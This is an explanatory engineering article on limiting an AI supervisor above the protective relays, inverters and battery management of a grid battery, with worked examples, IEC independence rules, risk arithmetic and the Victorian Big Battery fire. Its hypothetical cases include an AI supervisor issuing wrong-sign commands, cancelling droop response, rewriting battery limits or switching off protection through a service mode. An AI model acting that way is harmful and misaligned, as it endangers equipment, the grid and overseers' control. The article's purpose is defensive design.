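# Bounded authority for AI supervisory controllers above protective relays, inverter controls and battery management

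## Which layers control a grid battery, and where does an AI supervisor sit?

A grid battery is a power plant that stores electricity in battery cells, usually lithium-ion, and returns it to the network later. Its owners earn money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and by helping to keep the grid's frequency and voltage steady. Several layers of equipment control the plant. The lowest layers follow fixed rules and act within microseconds or milliseconds. The highest layers choose how much power the plant should deliver over the next minutes or hours. An AI supervisor belongs in these highest layers, above the local controllers. It is a learned or language-model-based system that recommends or issues commands. Bounded authority means that the supervisor can choose only among commands that engineers approved in advance, and that the devices that prevent fires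 and electrical damage keep working whatever it chooses.

Conventional software often occupies that position today. *Energy Storage Management Systems* (Nguyen, Byrne and colleagues, 2023), a handbook chapter from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes an energy management system that gathers operating data from the battery and its power converters, calculates how much to charge or discharge, and sends commands back down. An AI supervisor would replace the calculating part of this software or sit on top of it. Standards appear to cover this layer only thinly. *Recommended Practice for ESMS in Grid Applications* (Schoenwald, Nguyen and McDowall, 2026) is meant to address the software that dispatches the battery, which falls in a gap between two standards of the engineering body IEEE, one on battery management and one on connecting storage to the grid.

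### The example site

An example battery site can deliver 100 MW and store 200 MWh. Forty inverters of 2.5 MW each link the batteries to the site's alternating-current network, and the connection agreement caps power flow to or from the grid at 100 MW. When the site receives a new target, it may change its output by at most 20 MW per minute, so it needs five minutes to go from idle to full power. The state of charge, which is the energy left in the battery as a share of its capacity, must stay between 10% and 90%. That leaves 160 MWh for use, or 96 minutes at full power, ignoring losses.

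The example's lower limit of 10% charge is below the range recommended in *Tutorial on Inverter and Battery Management Best Practices* (Johnson, Raiford and colleagues, 2025). The tutorial advises keeping lithium-ion batteries between 20 and 90%, and reports that going outside that range typically causes the battery's own electronics to shut it down. That range would leave the site 140 MWh of usable energy. The example therefore assumes a battery whose manufacturer permits 10%, which an engineer at a real site would have to confirm.

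### One discharge command on its way to the grid

Suppose the site is idle at 70% charge and the AI supervisor, expecting high evening demand, commands a discharge of 60 MW for one hour from 18:00. The 60 MW is a setpoint, a target value for a lower controller. The supervisor has no sensors of its own and works from forecasts, prices and the plant data that lower layers report. ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a set of training slides, places setpoint changes on a scale of minutes and reserve and outage planning on a scale of hours. A command gate sits between the AI supervisor and the plant. It is a deterministic program that passes, alters or rejects each command.

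The setpoint then travels over the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the network of computers and screens that operators use to monitor a plant and send it commands. SCADA collects measurements, raises alarms and carries instructions, often in standard message formats such as Modbus or DNP3, but it does not regulate the battery.

Regulation begins with the plant controller, which is conventional and divides the site's power and voltage targets among its inverters. It measures power, voltage and frequency at the grid connection. Given a target of 60 MW, it raises total output by 20 MW per minute, and after three minutes each inverter delivers 1.5 MW. By 19:00 the site has supplied 58.5 MWh, and the battery's state of charge has fallen from 70% to about 41%.

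Programmable controllers in battery plants typically update every 20 to 100 milliseconds, according to Johnson and colleagues, but the plant responds more slowly because measurements and commands take time to travel. Some of the slowness is deliberate. *BPS-Connected Inverter-Based Resource Performance* (2018), a guideline from NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, recommends that the plant controller be at least ten times slower than the inverters' fast voltage control. Otherwise the two control loops can react to each other's corrections and become unstable. Likewise, an AI supervisor that issued a new target every second would be correcting a plant that had not yet settled.

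The plant controller also changes the output without any command from above. When generation exceeds consumption, grid frequency rises, and plants reduce their power in proportion under a rule called droop. In ESIG's example of a 5% droop, a 1% rise in frequency, from 60 to 60.6 Hz, removes 20% of rated power. The example site would drop from 60 to 40 MW. In practice, plants do not react within a small range of frequencies called a deadband. If the response starts at the edge of a 36 millihertz deadband, the reduction is 18.8 MW instead of 20 MW. A rise of 0.6 Hz is a large disturbance. For a step of 0.12 Hz, which NERC calls typical for defining the response, the same calculation gives a reduction of only 2.8 MW.

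The site's ramp limit does not apply to this response. At 20 MW per minute, a 20 MW change would take a minute, but under NERC's 2018 guideline the plant should begin reacting within half a second, complete 90% of the change within four seconds and settle within ten. It should then hold the new output until a control signal returns it to a setpoint. If an AI supervisor treated the missing 20 MW as a fault and raised the plant's setpoint to compensate, it would cancel the plant's support for the grid.

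#### Inside the inverter

An inverter turns the battery's direct current into alternating current by switching power transistors on and off. Johnson and colleagues report that older designs switch 4,000 to 8,000 times a second and the newest more than 40,000 times. Feedback loops set the switching pattern. An outer loop compares the inverter's power with its 1.5 MW setpoint and produces a target for the current. The inner current loop compares that target with the measured current and corrects the switching. *Agent-Based Distributed Energy Resources for Supporting Intelligence at the Grid Edge*, by Starke, Xiao and colleagues, describes hardware in which the current loop ran about every 100 microseconds and the converter exchanged messages with the layer above about every 10 milliseconds, so the loop ran around a hundred times per exchange. If a supervisor sends one setpoint every five minutes,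 this loop runs about three million times between setpoints.

The inverter must also time its current to match the grid's voltage wave. A phase-locked loop does this by estimating the wave's angle, responding within milliseconds. Grid-following inverters depend on this loop throughout their operation, taking the voltage wave as given and injecting current into it. A grid-forming inverter creates its own voltage wave and controls power by shifting that wave's angle, so it needs the loop mainly to synchronise before it starts. A grid-following inverter can treat a setpoint of 1.5 MW as a fixed target. According to Johnson and colleagues, a grid-forming inverter has to run on a droop line when connected to the grid, so its power shifts from the setpoint as frequency changes.

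Inverters protect their own transistors by limiting current, commonly to about 1.2 times the rated value for a few seconds. If voltage support takes priority, the current left for delivering energy is

I_d = √(I_rated² − I_q²),

where I_q is the reactive current, the part that supports voltage and carries no net energy. With reactive current at 60% of the rating, 80% remains. One of the site's inverters could then deliver at most 2 MW at normal voltage, even with a setpoint of 2.5 MW. When voltage leaves a band of roughly 10% around its nominal value, the inverters' local controls take over from the plant controller, as NERC's 2018 guideline explains. The converter controller that Starke and colleagues built likewise overwrites the operating mode it has received from above when a fault occurs.

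Fast local action can still be wrong. Plants are supposed to stay connected during brief disturbances, but NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Public Report* (2023) found that about a quarter of the reported facilities had phase-locked-loop trip settings that made needless shutdowns more likely during ordinary grid faults. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) counts more than 15,000 MW of unexpected generation reduction since 2016 in major events that planning studies had not predicted. Both documents cover inverter-based plants in general, so neither gives a failure rate for batteries, but they show that the equipment below a supervisor may behave differently from the model the supervisor uses for planning.

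#### Battery and grid connection

The battery management system (BMS) is the electronics that protect the cells. It measures cell voltage, current and temperature, and it estimates the state of charge from these measurements because no sensor can directly read the energy stored in a lithium-ion battery. The 70% at the start of the example was therefore an estimate. An error of five percentage points would amount to 10 MWh, or ten minutes of discharge at 60 MW. Temperature may also limit the discharge before stored energy does. Nguyen and colleagues note that batteries can become too hot well before they reach their low-voltage limit.

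The battery management system (BMS) communicates with the inverter to keep the commanded power within the battery's limits. If voltage, current or temperature goes out of range, the BMS opens the contactors, which are heavy electrically operated switches between the battery and the inverter. A BMS typically samples on a scale of seconds, though some systems sample on a scale of milliseconds. A shutdown can include a lockout that operators cannot clear through SCADA, in which case a new setpoint from the AI supervisor would have no effect.

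Johnson and colleagues give field examples from a small battery plant with three inverters on a local distribution line. During one grid fault of about 84 milliseconds, the BMS tripped on low direct-current voltage and shut down all three inverters. In other cases, the BMS opened a contactor because of voltage or current excursions during unbalanced faults. The manufacturer later changed the battery's protection settings so it could ride through such faults long enough for the relays to operate.

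The same tutorial says that battery plants often fail to reach their setpoints because the available power changes with temperature, state of charge and the number of units in service. It recommends adding an inverter management system that calculates the power limits in real time, keeps each setpoint within them and reports them to SCADA. Two of the four authors work for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes relays and controllers and so has a commercial interest in the recommendation. The problem is real, though. With four of its 40 inverters out of service, the example site can deliver only 90 MW, and a supervisor without that information would keep planning for 100 MW.

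Power passes from the inverters through transformers to the main circuit breaker, which can interrupt the very large currents of a short circuit. A protective relay measures current, voltage and frequency and trips the breaker when they cross set limits. Relay logic typically updates about every 4 milliseconds. In one recorded event, a transmission-line relay tripped after roughly 35 milliseconds, and the fault lasted about 56 milliseconds. Inverters make faults harder to detect because they can feed only slightly more than their rated current into a fault, while a conventional generator can feed about five times its rating. An inverter may also need up to 100 milliseconds to regain full control of that current.

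An interlock blocks an action until conditions are safe. For example, it might prevent an operator from closing the breaker while the voltages on its two sides are out of step. Engineers can build interlocks into wiring or logic. In the design by Starke and colleagues, the converter controller checks its operating state about every 5 milliseconds and permits certain functions only in certain states. A normal discharge command changes no relay setting and bypasses no interlock. If none of these devices intervenes, the 60 MW reaches the grid.

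The layers appear below in approximate order of speed. The device speeds come mainly from Johnson and colleagues, Starke and colleagues, and NERC's 2018 guideline, and the dispatch and scheduling timescales from ESIG.

| Layer | What it measures or receives | What it can change | Time scale | What it does without a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching and inner current loop | Inverter current | Transistor switching | 25–250 microseconds per switching cycle; about 100 microseconds per control round | Limits current |
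| Phase-locked loop | Angle of the grid voltage | Timing of the inverter's current | Milliseconds | Tracks the grid |
| Protective relay and breaker | Current, voltage, frequency | Breaker position | About 4 milliseconds per logic update; tens of milliseconds for a trip | Disconnects faulty equipment |
| Inverter voltage loop on the direct-current side | Direct-current voltage | Target for the current loop | 17–100 milliseconds (one to six grid cycles) | Holds the voltage steady |
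| Plant controller | Power, voltage and frequency at the connection | Inverter setpoints | 20–100 milliseconds per update; seconds for the plant's response | Responds to frequency and voltage |
| BMS and contactors | Cell voltage, current, temperature | Power limits, contactor position | Usually seconds, sometimes milliseconds | Disconnects the battery |
| Operators using SCADA | Plant data and alarms | Site setpoints, equipment status | Minutes | SCADA raises alarms |
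| AI supervisor | Forecasts, prices, reported plant state | Site setpoint, within bounds | Minutes | Nothing that safety depends on |
| Scheduling | Expected demand, reserves, outages | Operating plan | Hours | Nothing |

### Control and protection

These layers perform two functions, control and protection. Control compares a measurement with a desired value and keeps adjusting the plant to close the gap. Protection monitors for a dangerous condition and disconnects equipment when it occurs, which usually prevents the controllers from meeting their targets. For example, the plant controller that holds the plant at 60 MW provides control, and the relay that opens the breaker during a short circuit provides protection.

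Some devices perform both control and protection. An inverter regulates its current continuously but shuts down if it loses control of that current, and a BMS balances the charge among cells but also opens contactors, so it is safer to classify functions than devices. Within battery safety, Nguyen and colleagues also distinguish passive measures such as fuses, which do nothing until a fault triggers them, from active measures such as the BMS, which measure and then act through a switch. An AI supervisor's setpoint belongs wholly to control. Protection has to work from its own measurements, whether or not there is a supervisor above it.

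Speed alone does not distinguish control from protection. The inner current loop performs control but is faster than any relay in the table, and a BMS may take seconds to protect an overheating battery by disconnecting it. Engineers deciding what a supervisor may act on could therefore mistake a slow protective function for something a slow AI could manage.

### The Purdue model and a spacecraft design

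Industrial engineers often describe such a hierarchy with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment and computer networks into levels from 0 to 5. The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use it in joint guidance on AI in operational technology (the computer systems that run physical equipment). Level 0 contains field devices such as sensors and actuators, and level 1 contains local controllers. Level 2 supervises a single process through SCADA, while level 3 supervises the whole site and archives data. Levels 4 and 5 contain business networks.

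At the example site, sensors, breakers and contactors would belong to level 0. Relays, inverter controls and the BMS fit level 1. The plant controller's hardware also fits level 1, though its site-wide task brings it close to level 2. The AI supervisor would sit at level 3 and send its setpoints down through SCADA, while energy trading would remain at level 4 or 5. Level 3 is a less natural place for a language model, because the guidance associates predictive machine learning mainly with levels 0 to 3 and language models with levels 4 and 5. It also advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. A supervisor that used a language model to issue setpoints would bring a technology from the business networks into plant operations.

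The Purdue model describes where a device sits in the hierarchy, so a relay and a plant controller can share level 1 although one performs protection and the other control. A rule that allowed an AI to write to level 1 would let it write to both.

A NASA design separates the layers more clearly. Csank, Soeder and colleagues (2019), in *A Control Framework for Autonomous Smart Grids for Space Power Applications*, propose a spacecraft power system that must operate without help from Earth, since messages on a Mars mission can take more than 15 minutes to arrive. A vehicle manager at the top schedules loads and pursues the mission's objectives. A controller below it manages the power subsystem. A reactive layer at the bottom carries out setpoints and trips circuits by itself when current or voltage crosses a limit. This layer may take several seconds to trip on a small overcurrent, but it trips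 in less than a second when the current is ten times the maximum.

Carbone (2019), in slides that share the paper's title, puts the rates at about a million checks a second in the protective hardware, 20 to 100 in the local controllers and 1 to 10 in the system controller. The higher layer is useful because it has a wider view of the system. If a motor's rotor jams, the power subsystem may report an overcurrent and the motor subsystem a stalled rotor. The vehicle manager determines that both reports have the same cause, but the reactive layer can trip without that diagnosis.

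The parallel with a grid battery is close but incomplete. NASA's designers used machine learning in the middle layer, to detect anomalies and predict failures, and expert systems and statistical methods in the top layer. Their results come from simulations of a conceptual spacecraft power system. The design therefore supports the logic of dividing control into layers, but provides little evidence of how reliably an AI supervisor would run a commercial battery.

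### Advising and acting

AI supervisors in the same position can have very different powers. An advisory supervisor displays "discharge at 60 MW from 18:00", and an operator decides whether to enter the setpoint. An acting supervisor sends the setpoint itself, within bounds engineers have fixed. Some levels of authority fall between these two. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe the basic difference as one between passive and active AI, and they urge caution with active AI because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

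The technology in traditional grid control centres mainly advises operators, according to *Enhanced System Supervision and Control* (Dimeas, Hatziargyriou and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission. In almost all transmission control centres, the only closed-loop technology is load-frequency control, which automatically adjusts generation to keep the grid in balance. An AI supervisor that acts at a battery site, rather than advising operators, would therefore depart from control-room practice, even if every device below it stayed the same.

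Suppose the supervisor gets the sign wrong and commands the battery to charge at 60 MW when the grid needs it to discharge at 60 MW. If the supervisor only gives advice, an operator could catch the mistake before it takes effect. If it acts directly, the site would be drawing 60 MW three minutes later, leaving the grid 120 MW short of what it needed. The command is within the ramp and connection limits, and the battery could absorb the energy for about 41 minutes before reaching 90% charge. No relay would trip during that time, because the equipment would not be in danger.

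## Why must protection work without the AI supervisor?

The wrong-sign command leaves the grid short of power without harming the battery, but other mistakes can damage equipment. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the data link from one battery container freezes, so the AI supervisor keeps receiving a cell temperature of 25°C while it swings the site between full charge and full discharge. Each command stays within the site's power limit, yet the cells in that container grow hotter until something has to disconnect them. This is a demand on protection, meaning that protection has to act because the layers above it let a hazard develop. The supervisor cannot be relied on to act, because the frozen reading that caused the overheating also hides it. The BMS can act because it reads the sensors inside the container directly.

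### Fixed rules for tripping and blocking

A trip is deterministic if the same measurements always produce the same result, by a rule that an engineer can work out on paper beforehand. Overcurrent relays are the classic case. Many of them follow the standard inverse curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes electrical standards:

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

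Here t is the time in seconds before the relay trips, I is the measured current, and Is is the set current above which the relay starts timing. TMS, the time multiplier setting, scales the whole curve. With TMS at 0.1 and a current five times the set value, 5^0.02 is about 1.0327, so the relay trips after 0.014 / 0.0327, or about 0.43 seconds. It trips after 1.0 second at twice the set current and 0.30 seconds at ten times. At or below the set current, it never trips.

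The curve is inverse because larger currents damage equipment sooner. It also lets engineers decide which of two relays acts first. Suppose the relay nearest a fault has a TMS of 0.1 and the one behind it has 0.2. At five times their set currents, the nearer relay operates in 0.43 seconds and the one behind waits 0.86 seconds, which leaves the nearer breaker time to clear the fault. The formula does not use forecasts, prices or setpoints, so these times stay the same if an AI supervisor is wrong, silent or switched off.

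A BMS trip also follows fixed rules, though it uses more measurements. As a cell approaches its maximum voltage during charging, the BMS can lower the charging power it will accept. If the voltage passes a fixed trip limit and stays there for a set delay, the BMS opens the contactors. It can also trip on a rapid change in direct-current voltage. Johnson and colleagues note that United States fire tests for lithium batteries, which concern thermal runaway (a cell heating itself faster than it can cool), include the BMS in what must pass. A supervisor able to rewrite the BMS limits could therefore take the battery outside the conditions under which it passed.

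A hardwired interlock needs no computer. The coil that closes the main breaker can be wired through a contact on the earthing switch, which connects the line to ground so that people can work on it. While the earthing switch is closed, its contact is open and no current can reach the coil, so neither an operator's click nor a supervisor's command can close the breaker. In an emergency-stop circuit, current flows continuously through the stop buttons to hold a contactor closed, so pressing a button or cutting the wire opens the contactor. Breakers, however, often need power to trip, so losing that power is dangerous.

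### What the standards mean by independence

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions carried out by electrical and programmable equipment, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries. This section uses IEC 61511 only as a model for separating safety functions from ordinary control, because a grid battery is not a process plant. An engineer would still have to establish which standards apply to a particular site. The requirements below come from the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003). A 2016 edition has replaced it (CENELEC, *Functional safety*, 2017), but it takes much the same approach to independence, according to a commentary by the safety consultancy Kenexis.

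Independence means that no single failure or change can both create a dangerous condition and stop protection from responding to it. Designers most easily lose independence in the sensors. IEC forbids using one device for both control and protection if its failure would create a demand on the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Such a failure would create the demand and disable the protection at the same time. In the example of the hot afternoon, the data link failed but the BMS still measured the true temperature. Had the sensor itself stuck at 25°C, the BMS would also have lacked the true temperature. A temperature trip therefore needs either a sensor that does not supply the supervisor's data or several sensors that the BMS compares with one another. The supervisor may still read protection data, since the standard lets control and protection exchange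 operating information if this does not compromise safety.

The logic has to be separate too. Under IEC's rules, any hardware or software that could impair a safety function counts as part of the safety system and has to meet the same requirements. An AI supervisor running on the computer that makes the trip decisions would fall under this rule, and a learned model would be very hard to qualify. A backup computer does not remove the need for separation. Kenexis explains that a standby controller takes over only when the system detects a failure in the main one, and that the two share firmware and other components.

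Protection logic can share a cabinet with control logic and still be separate from it. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, reports that integrated control and safety systems are increasingly common, though fully combined designs are still few. Suppliers keep the functions apart with separate processors, dedicated input and output modules, and deliberately different hardware or software. In battery plants, Johnson and colleagues see some risk in merging battery management, inverter management and plant control into one controller. They note that fire suppression commonly has its own system for warranty and liability reasons.

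The same reasoning applies to the final elements, the devices that physically interrupt power. Using the contactors for every routine start and stop would wear them out, and the BMS needs them in an emergency, so it is better to stop the inverters electronically and keep the contactors for faults. Where control and protection must share a contactor, the trip should act directly on its coil so that no "close" command can override it. Once protection has put the plant in a safe state, IEC requires the plant to stay there until someone resets it. IEC also requires a manual means of shutdown, such as a stop button, that does not pass through the trip logic. Designers can write exceptions to both rules into the safety specification, so an owner should check that none was added just to accommodate the supervisor.

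Under the standard, if equipment does not go to a safe state by itself when its power supply fails, designers have to provide backup power and detect both the loss of power and a broken circuit. A breaker that needs power to trip should therefore not depend on the supply that feeds the supervisor's computer.

Shared access for making changes is harder to see than a shared wire, and it probably matters more for an AI supervisor, which is software on a network. IEC counts functions as adequately independent only if programming access to the ordinary software cannot cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. Kenexis lists engineering tools, program databases, networks and bypass tools among what an assessor should examine. If technicians use the same workstation and password to update the supervisor and set the relays, the two are connected even without a cable between them.

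The current edition also limits how much protection an owner may claim from ordinary control. One function in the control system may count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. If the control system caused the problem, the owner may count only one further function inside it. Kenexis justifies the limit with fault-tree analysis, which traces how combinations of component failures lead to an accident. Two functions that share only a processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but the shared processor prevents additional functions from raising that to 1,000. On this view, an owner could not claim a thousandfold reduction by combining a supervisor's self-check, a limit in the plant controller and a SCADA alarm.

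### How often would protection fail?

We can estimate the benefit of independence with a simple multiplication. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the rate of harmful events for a single layer of protection as the demand rate times the probability that protection fails when needed. Suppose conventional control creates 0.05 demands a year, one every 20 years, and protection fails on 1% of them. Harm then occurs 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. If an AI supervisor raises the demand rate tenfold, to 0.5 a year, and protection still fails on 1% of demands, harm occurs 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years.

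This calculation assumes that whatever creates the demand leaves protection untouched. Suppose instead that 5% of the supervisor's faults also disable protection, for example through a shared sensor or a setting it was able to change. If D is the demand rate, p the probability that protection fails by itself, and c the share of demands that arrive with protection already disabled, harm occurs at the rate

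H = D × (c + (1 − c) × p).

With D = 0.5, c = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the result is 0.5 × 0.0595, or about 0.03 a year. That is about once in 34 years, within the working life of many plants. When the supervisor both causes a demand and disables the protection against it, engineers call this a common-cause failure. The formula assumes the supervisor causes all 0.5 demands a year. If 0.05 of them still come from elsewhere and leave protection intact, the result falls only slightly, to 0.027.

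| Arrangement | Demands per year | Share that also disables protection | Harmful events per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few demands, separate protection | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Many demands, separate protection | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Few demands, shared failures | 0.05 | 5% | 0.003 | 340 years |
| Many demands, shared failures | 0.5 | 5% | 0.03 | 34 years |

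With separation alone, harm is still ten times as frequent as under conventional control. Limiting the supervisor's commands until demands fall back to 0.05 a year, without removing the shared failures, leaves harm about six times as frequent. The site needs both measures to bring harm back to its original frequency.

Buying better relays is a poor substitute for either. If protection failed on 0.1% of demands instead of 1%, the last row of the table would improve from about 0.030 to 0.025, because shared failures account for 0.025. With p at 1%, shared failures contribute as much as ordinary relay failures once they accompany about one demand in a hundred. Nobody could confirm a share that small by watching one site, so designers have to find the shared parts and remove them.

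All these inputs are illustrative, and the starting figure is somewhat generous. For a control system not built to its standard, IEC does not allow an analyst to assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or 0.088 a year. At that rate, the first row becomes about 0.0009. The AI supervisor's rate of 0.5 a year is assumed, not measured. The standard also requires the owner to compare the assumed number of demands with the number that actually occur, but the comparison is slow. If demands arrive at random at a true rate of 0.5 a year, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in the first year.

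#### More than one demand a year

The multiplication stops working when demands become frequent. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) describes the three modes in IEC 61508. A safety function that acts only on demand is in low-demand mode if demands occur no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if they occur more often. A function that keeps the plant safe as part of normal operation is in continuous mode.

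The distinction exists because of hidden faults. A relay that has failed silently looks the same as a healthy one until a test or a real fault exposes it. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ and technicians test every τ years, the average probability of finding the relay dead is about λτ/2. A 1% probability with yearly tests thus implies one hidden failure in 50 years, or 0.02 a year. If a badly behaved supervisor causes 20 demands a year, multiplying 20 by 0.01 gives 0.2 harmful events a year, ten times the rate of hidden failures. The true rate of harmful events cannot exceed 0.02 a year, because the next demand normally exposes a hidden failure. The chip maker Analog Devices states more generally that harmful events cannot outnumber the safety function's own undetected dangerous failures. This limit does not cover shared causes, which both create a demand and disable protection. If protection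 were disabled during 5% of those 20 demands, there would be one harmful event a year.

The standards therefore use a probability of failure per demand for low-demand functions and a rate of dangerous failures per hour for continuous functions. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 permits either measure for high-demand functions without explaining how to choose. In their example, the owner of a gas plant uses the per-demand method for a pressure-relief function. To hold the risk constant, the owner would have to test the function 3.6 times a year if it faced two demands a year, and about 36 times if it faced twenty. They call such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because testing wears out the equipment, and suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

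Hardware requirements also change with how often a safety function is called on. Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and each level cuts the permitted failure probability tenfold. At level 2, which covers probabilities from 0.1% to 1% per demand, IEC 61511 lets a low-demand function depend on a single device. A high-demand function at that level must keep working after one device fails. An AI supervisor that increased a site's trips from one every few years to several a year could therefore leave it with too little protective hardware, even if the relays were unchanged.

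Kenexis considers the one-year line technically wrong and would classify functions by how often technicians test them. The simple relay model supports this, because its two ways of calculating give the same result at 2/τ demands a year, where τ is the time between tests in years. That is two demands a year with yearly tests and 24 with monthly ones. The fixed line is convenient, but an owner should check the testing schedule before relying on it.

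### The Victorian Big Battery fire

An accident in Australia that involved no AI shows how one ordinary action can remove several protections at once. The Victorian Big Battery is a 300 MW, 450 MWh site with 212 Tesla Megapacks, battery units the size of a shipping container. On 30 July 2021, during commissioning, one Megapack caught fire and the fire spread to its neighbour.

The *Statement of Technical Findings* from Energy Safe Victoria, the state's safety regulator, reports that the Megapack had been in service for 13 hours when someone used a key lock to switch it to an off-line service mode, because it was no longer needed for commissioning. The regulator found that they had operated the lock correctly. But turning the key also shut down the battery cooling system, the battery protection system and the telemetry that reported the unit's condition. The protection system included a high-voltage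 controller that could have disconnected the faulty battery by firing a pyrotechnic fuse, a small explosive device that cuts the circuit.

A separate weakness had already kept the operators from monitoring the unit. The SCADA system needed 24 hours to map a new Megapack before it provided full data. This one had run for only 13 hours, and the control facility received no alarms.

Energy-Storage.news' *Investigation confirms cause of fire at Tesla's Victorian Big Battery in Australia* (2022) summarises a later specialist report on the fire. The liquid cooling system inside one Megapack most likely leaked and caused a short circuit, which set fire to an electronic component. The heat drove cells in the adjacent compartment into thermal runaway. Staff noticed smoke at about 10 a.m., and the fire reached a second Megapack about 15 cm away. Winds of up to 35 mph helped it spread, whereas the standard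 burn test allows for only about 12 mph. The fire burned itself out over six hours, destroying both units but injuring nobody.

The regulator concluded that, without the contributory factors, people or automatic equipment would probably have contained the initial fault. The finding rests partly on testing and reconstruction by Tesla, which supplied much of the evidence about its own product. But the project's own statement, Victorian Big Battery's *Energisation Restarting*, agrees on the central point that the service mode "removed fault protections". It also calls the sequence of events unlikely. The leak may have been unlikely, but turning the key was certain to remove protection because the unit was designed to work that way.

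In the risk formula, the probability that the unit's battery protection would fail on demand had risen from a small number to one. Battery cells hold their energy whether or not anyone is using them, and they can burn while disconnected from the grid. The designers had apparently treated "off-line" as equivalent to "safe", which is roughly right for the inverter side of a battery but not for the cells. Cell protection must therefore stay on in every operating mode, including service, standby, maintenance and commissioning, until the hazard has gone.

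The remedies followed this reasoning in part. The high-voltage controller now stays in service when the key lock isolates a unit, and a revised procedure ensures that telemetry is working when staff use the key. SCADA maps a new unit in one hour instead of 24, and staff verify the mapping before power flows. New firmware raises an alarm when a battery module loses its electrical isolation and takes the module out of service until someone investigates. Workers pressure-test each cooling system on site before use and then inspect it for leaks. Energy Safe Victoria does not list continued cooling in service mode among the changes, and at the time of its statement designers were still working on how to stop fire spreading between units.

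An AI supervisor could easily repeat the mistake. At the example site, it might reasonably propose to "put container 17 in service mode" to save the power that pumps and fans use. If that mode also disabled protection, this routine-sounding command would reduce safety more than almost any setpoint, even though it changes no relay setting and requests no dangerous amount of power. Engineers have to trace what each mode switches off before they let software choose between modes.

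### Should protection adapt to the grid?

Critics of fixed protection worry that a relay that takes no input from the systems above it loses information it could use. Inverters make this a real problem because they feed so little current into a fault.

A relay using the inverse curve can work exactly as set and still fail to trip when inverters replace a generator. In the example site, a relay at the edge measures the current the site feeds into a fault outside. Its set current has to be above full load, say 1.1 times the site's rated current, or it would trip in normal operation. With TMS at 0.1 and a generator supplying five times rated current, the relay would trip in 0.46 seconds. With inverters supplying 1.2 times rated current, it would need 8 seconds, but inverters typically sustain that current for only a few seconds. If half of the 40 inverters are out of service, the fault current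 is just 0.6 times the site's rated current and the relay never starts timing.

Bobcek, Bencsik and colleagues conclude in *The future of electrical power grid protection* that protection should move to central software that adapts as the grid changes. Their system compares two independent sets of measurements, one from the relays and one from inverters and smart meters. If the two voltage readings differ by less than a threshold, typically 2 to 5% of nominal, the software may override the relays' settings, block some of their functions or order a trip itself. If the difference is larger, the relays return to conservative local settings. Machine learning helps predict faults, but the critical trip logic uses decision trees that engineers can audit, because the designers consider an unexplained neural network unacceptable for protection.

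Returning to local settings is a sensible precaution against false data, but it protects less against a wrong decision based on true data. Two meters may agree on the voltage to within 1% while the software miscalculates the set current or misidentifies which lines are connected. Once the software has blocked a relay function, the central computer has to provide that protection, which then depends on networks, power and updates. This design deliberately introduces the common-cause failure from the risk arithmetic.

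The evidence for the design is also thin. Bobcek and colleagues simulated one residential low-voltage feeder with solar panels and report that the system could tell a voltage rise caused by solar power from a fault that draws little current. In the first case it usefully reduced the inverters' output instead of cutting off the whole feeder. But the simulated voltage peaked at 245 V, below the 252 V limit at which conventional protection would have tripped, so the simulation seems not to have tested the decision that matters most. They describe the slower data stream as suitable for problems that develop over seconds, which excludes short circuits.

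A more cautious approach is to let protection switch among settings that engineers have computed and tested in advance. Some of this switching needs no communication. A short circuit pulls voltage down and normal load does not, so a relay can use a much lower set current whenever voltage collapses. This rule is still fixed, and an engineer can check it on paper. If the lower set current is 0.4 times the site's rating, a fault current of 1.2 times the rating is three times the set current, and the relay trips in 0.63 seconds. With half the inverters in service, it trips in 1.7 seconds.

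With only ten inverters running, the fault current falls to 0.3 times the rating and even this relay fails to respond. The engineers could prepare a second group of settings for this case, with a low-voltage set current of 0.1, which brings the trip time back to 0.63 seconds. Many digital relays can store several groups. The engineers would test each group against simulated and injected faults, lock the values, and have a simple circuit select the group according to how many inverter breakers are closed. An AI supervisor might at most request one of the tested groups, and only under strict conditions. It would never calculate a new setting for immediate use. Johnson and colleagues describe a related division of labour, in which an inverter management system calculates how much fault current the plant can supply at the moment and passes the figure to adaptive protection.

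Bobcek and colleagues reject stored groups as too static for grids dominated by inverters. The objection has some merit, because engineers can prepare only for arrangements they have thought of. A few groups may cover one battery site, but a network with many solar plants, batteries and switchable lines has far more states than anyone could test, and some of those states depend on equipment that the site cannot monitor.

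Protection also depends on choosing the right group. If the low-current group stayed active with all 40 inverters running, a brief voltage dip from a distant fault could needlessly disconnect the whole site in about 0.3 seconds, which might harm the grid. The opposite mistake would leave a fault undetected. The selection circuit is therefore part of the protection system and must be as independent of the supervisor as the relay is. Values fixed in advance can still be poor, as NERC's finding about phase-locked-loop trip settings showed.

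## Which actions should an AI supervisor be allowed to take?

The authority an action requires should depend on what it can change and how easily someone can undo it, because its size in megawatts is a poor guide. Switching a relay to another tested group of settings moves no power, but it changes how the site will respond to the next short circuit. Taking the site from idle to 60 MW has a large effect within three minutes, but an operator can reverse most of it in another three.

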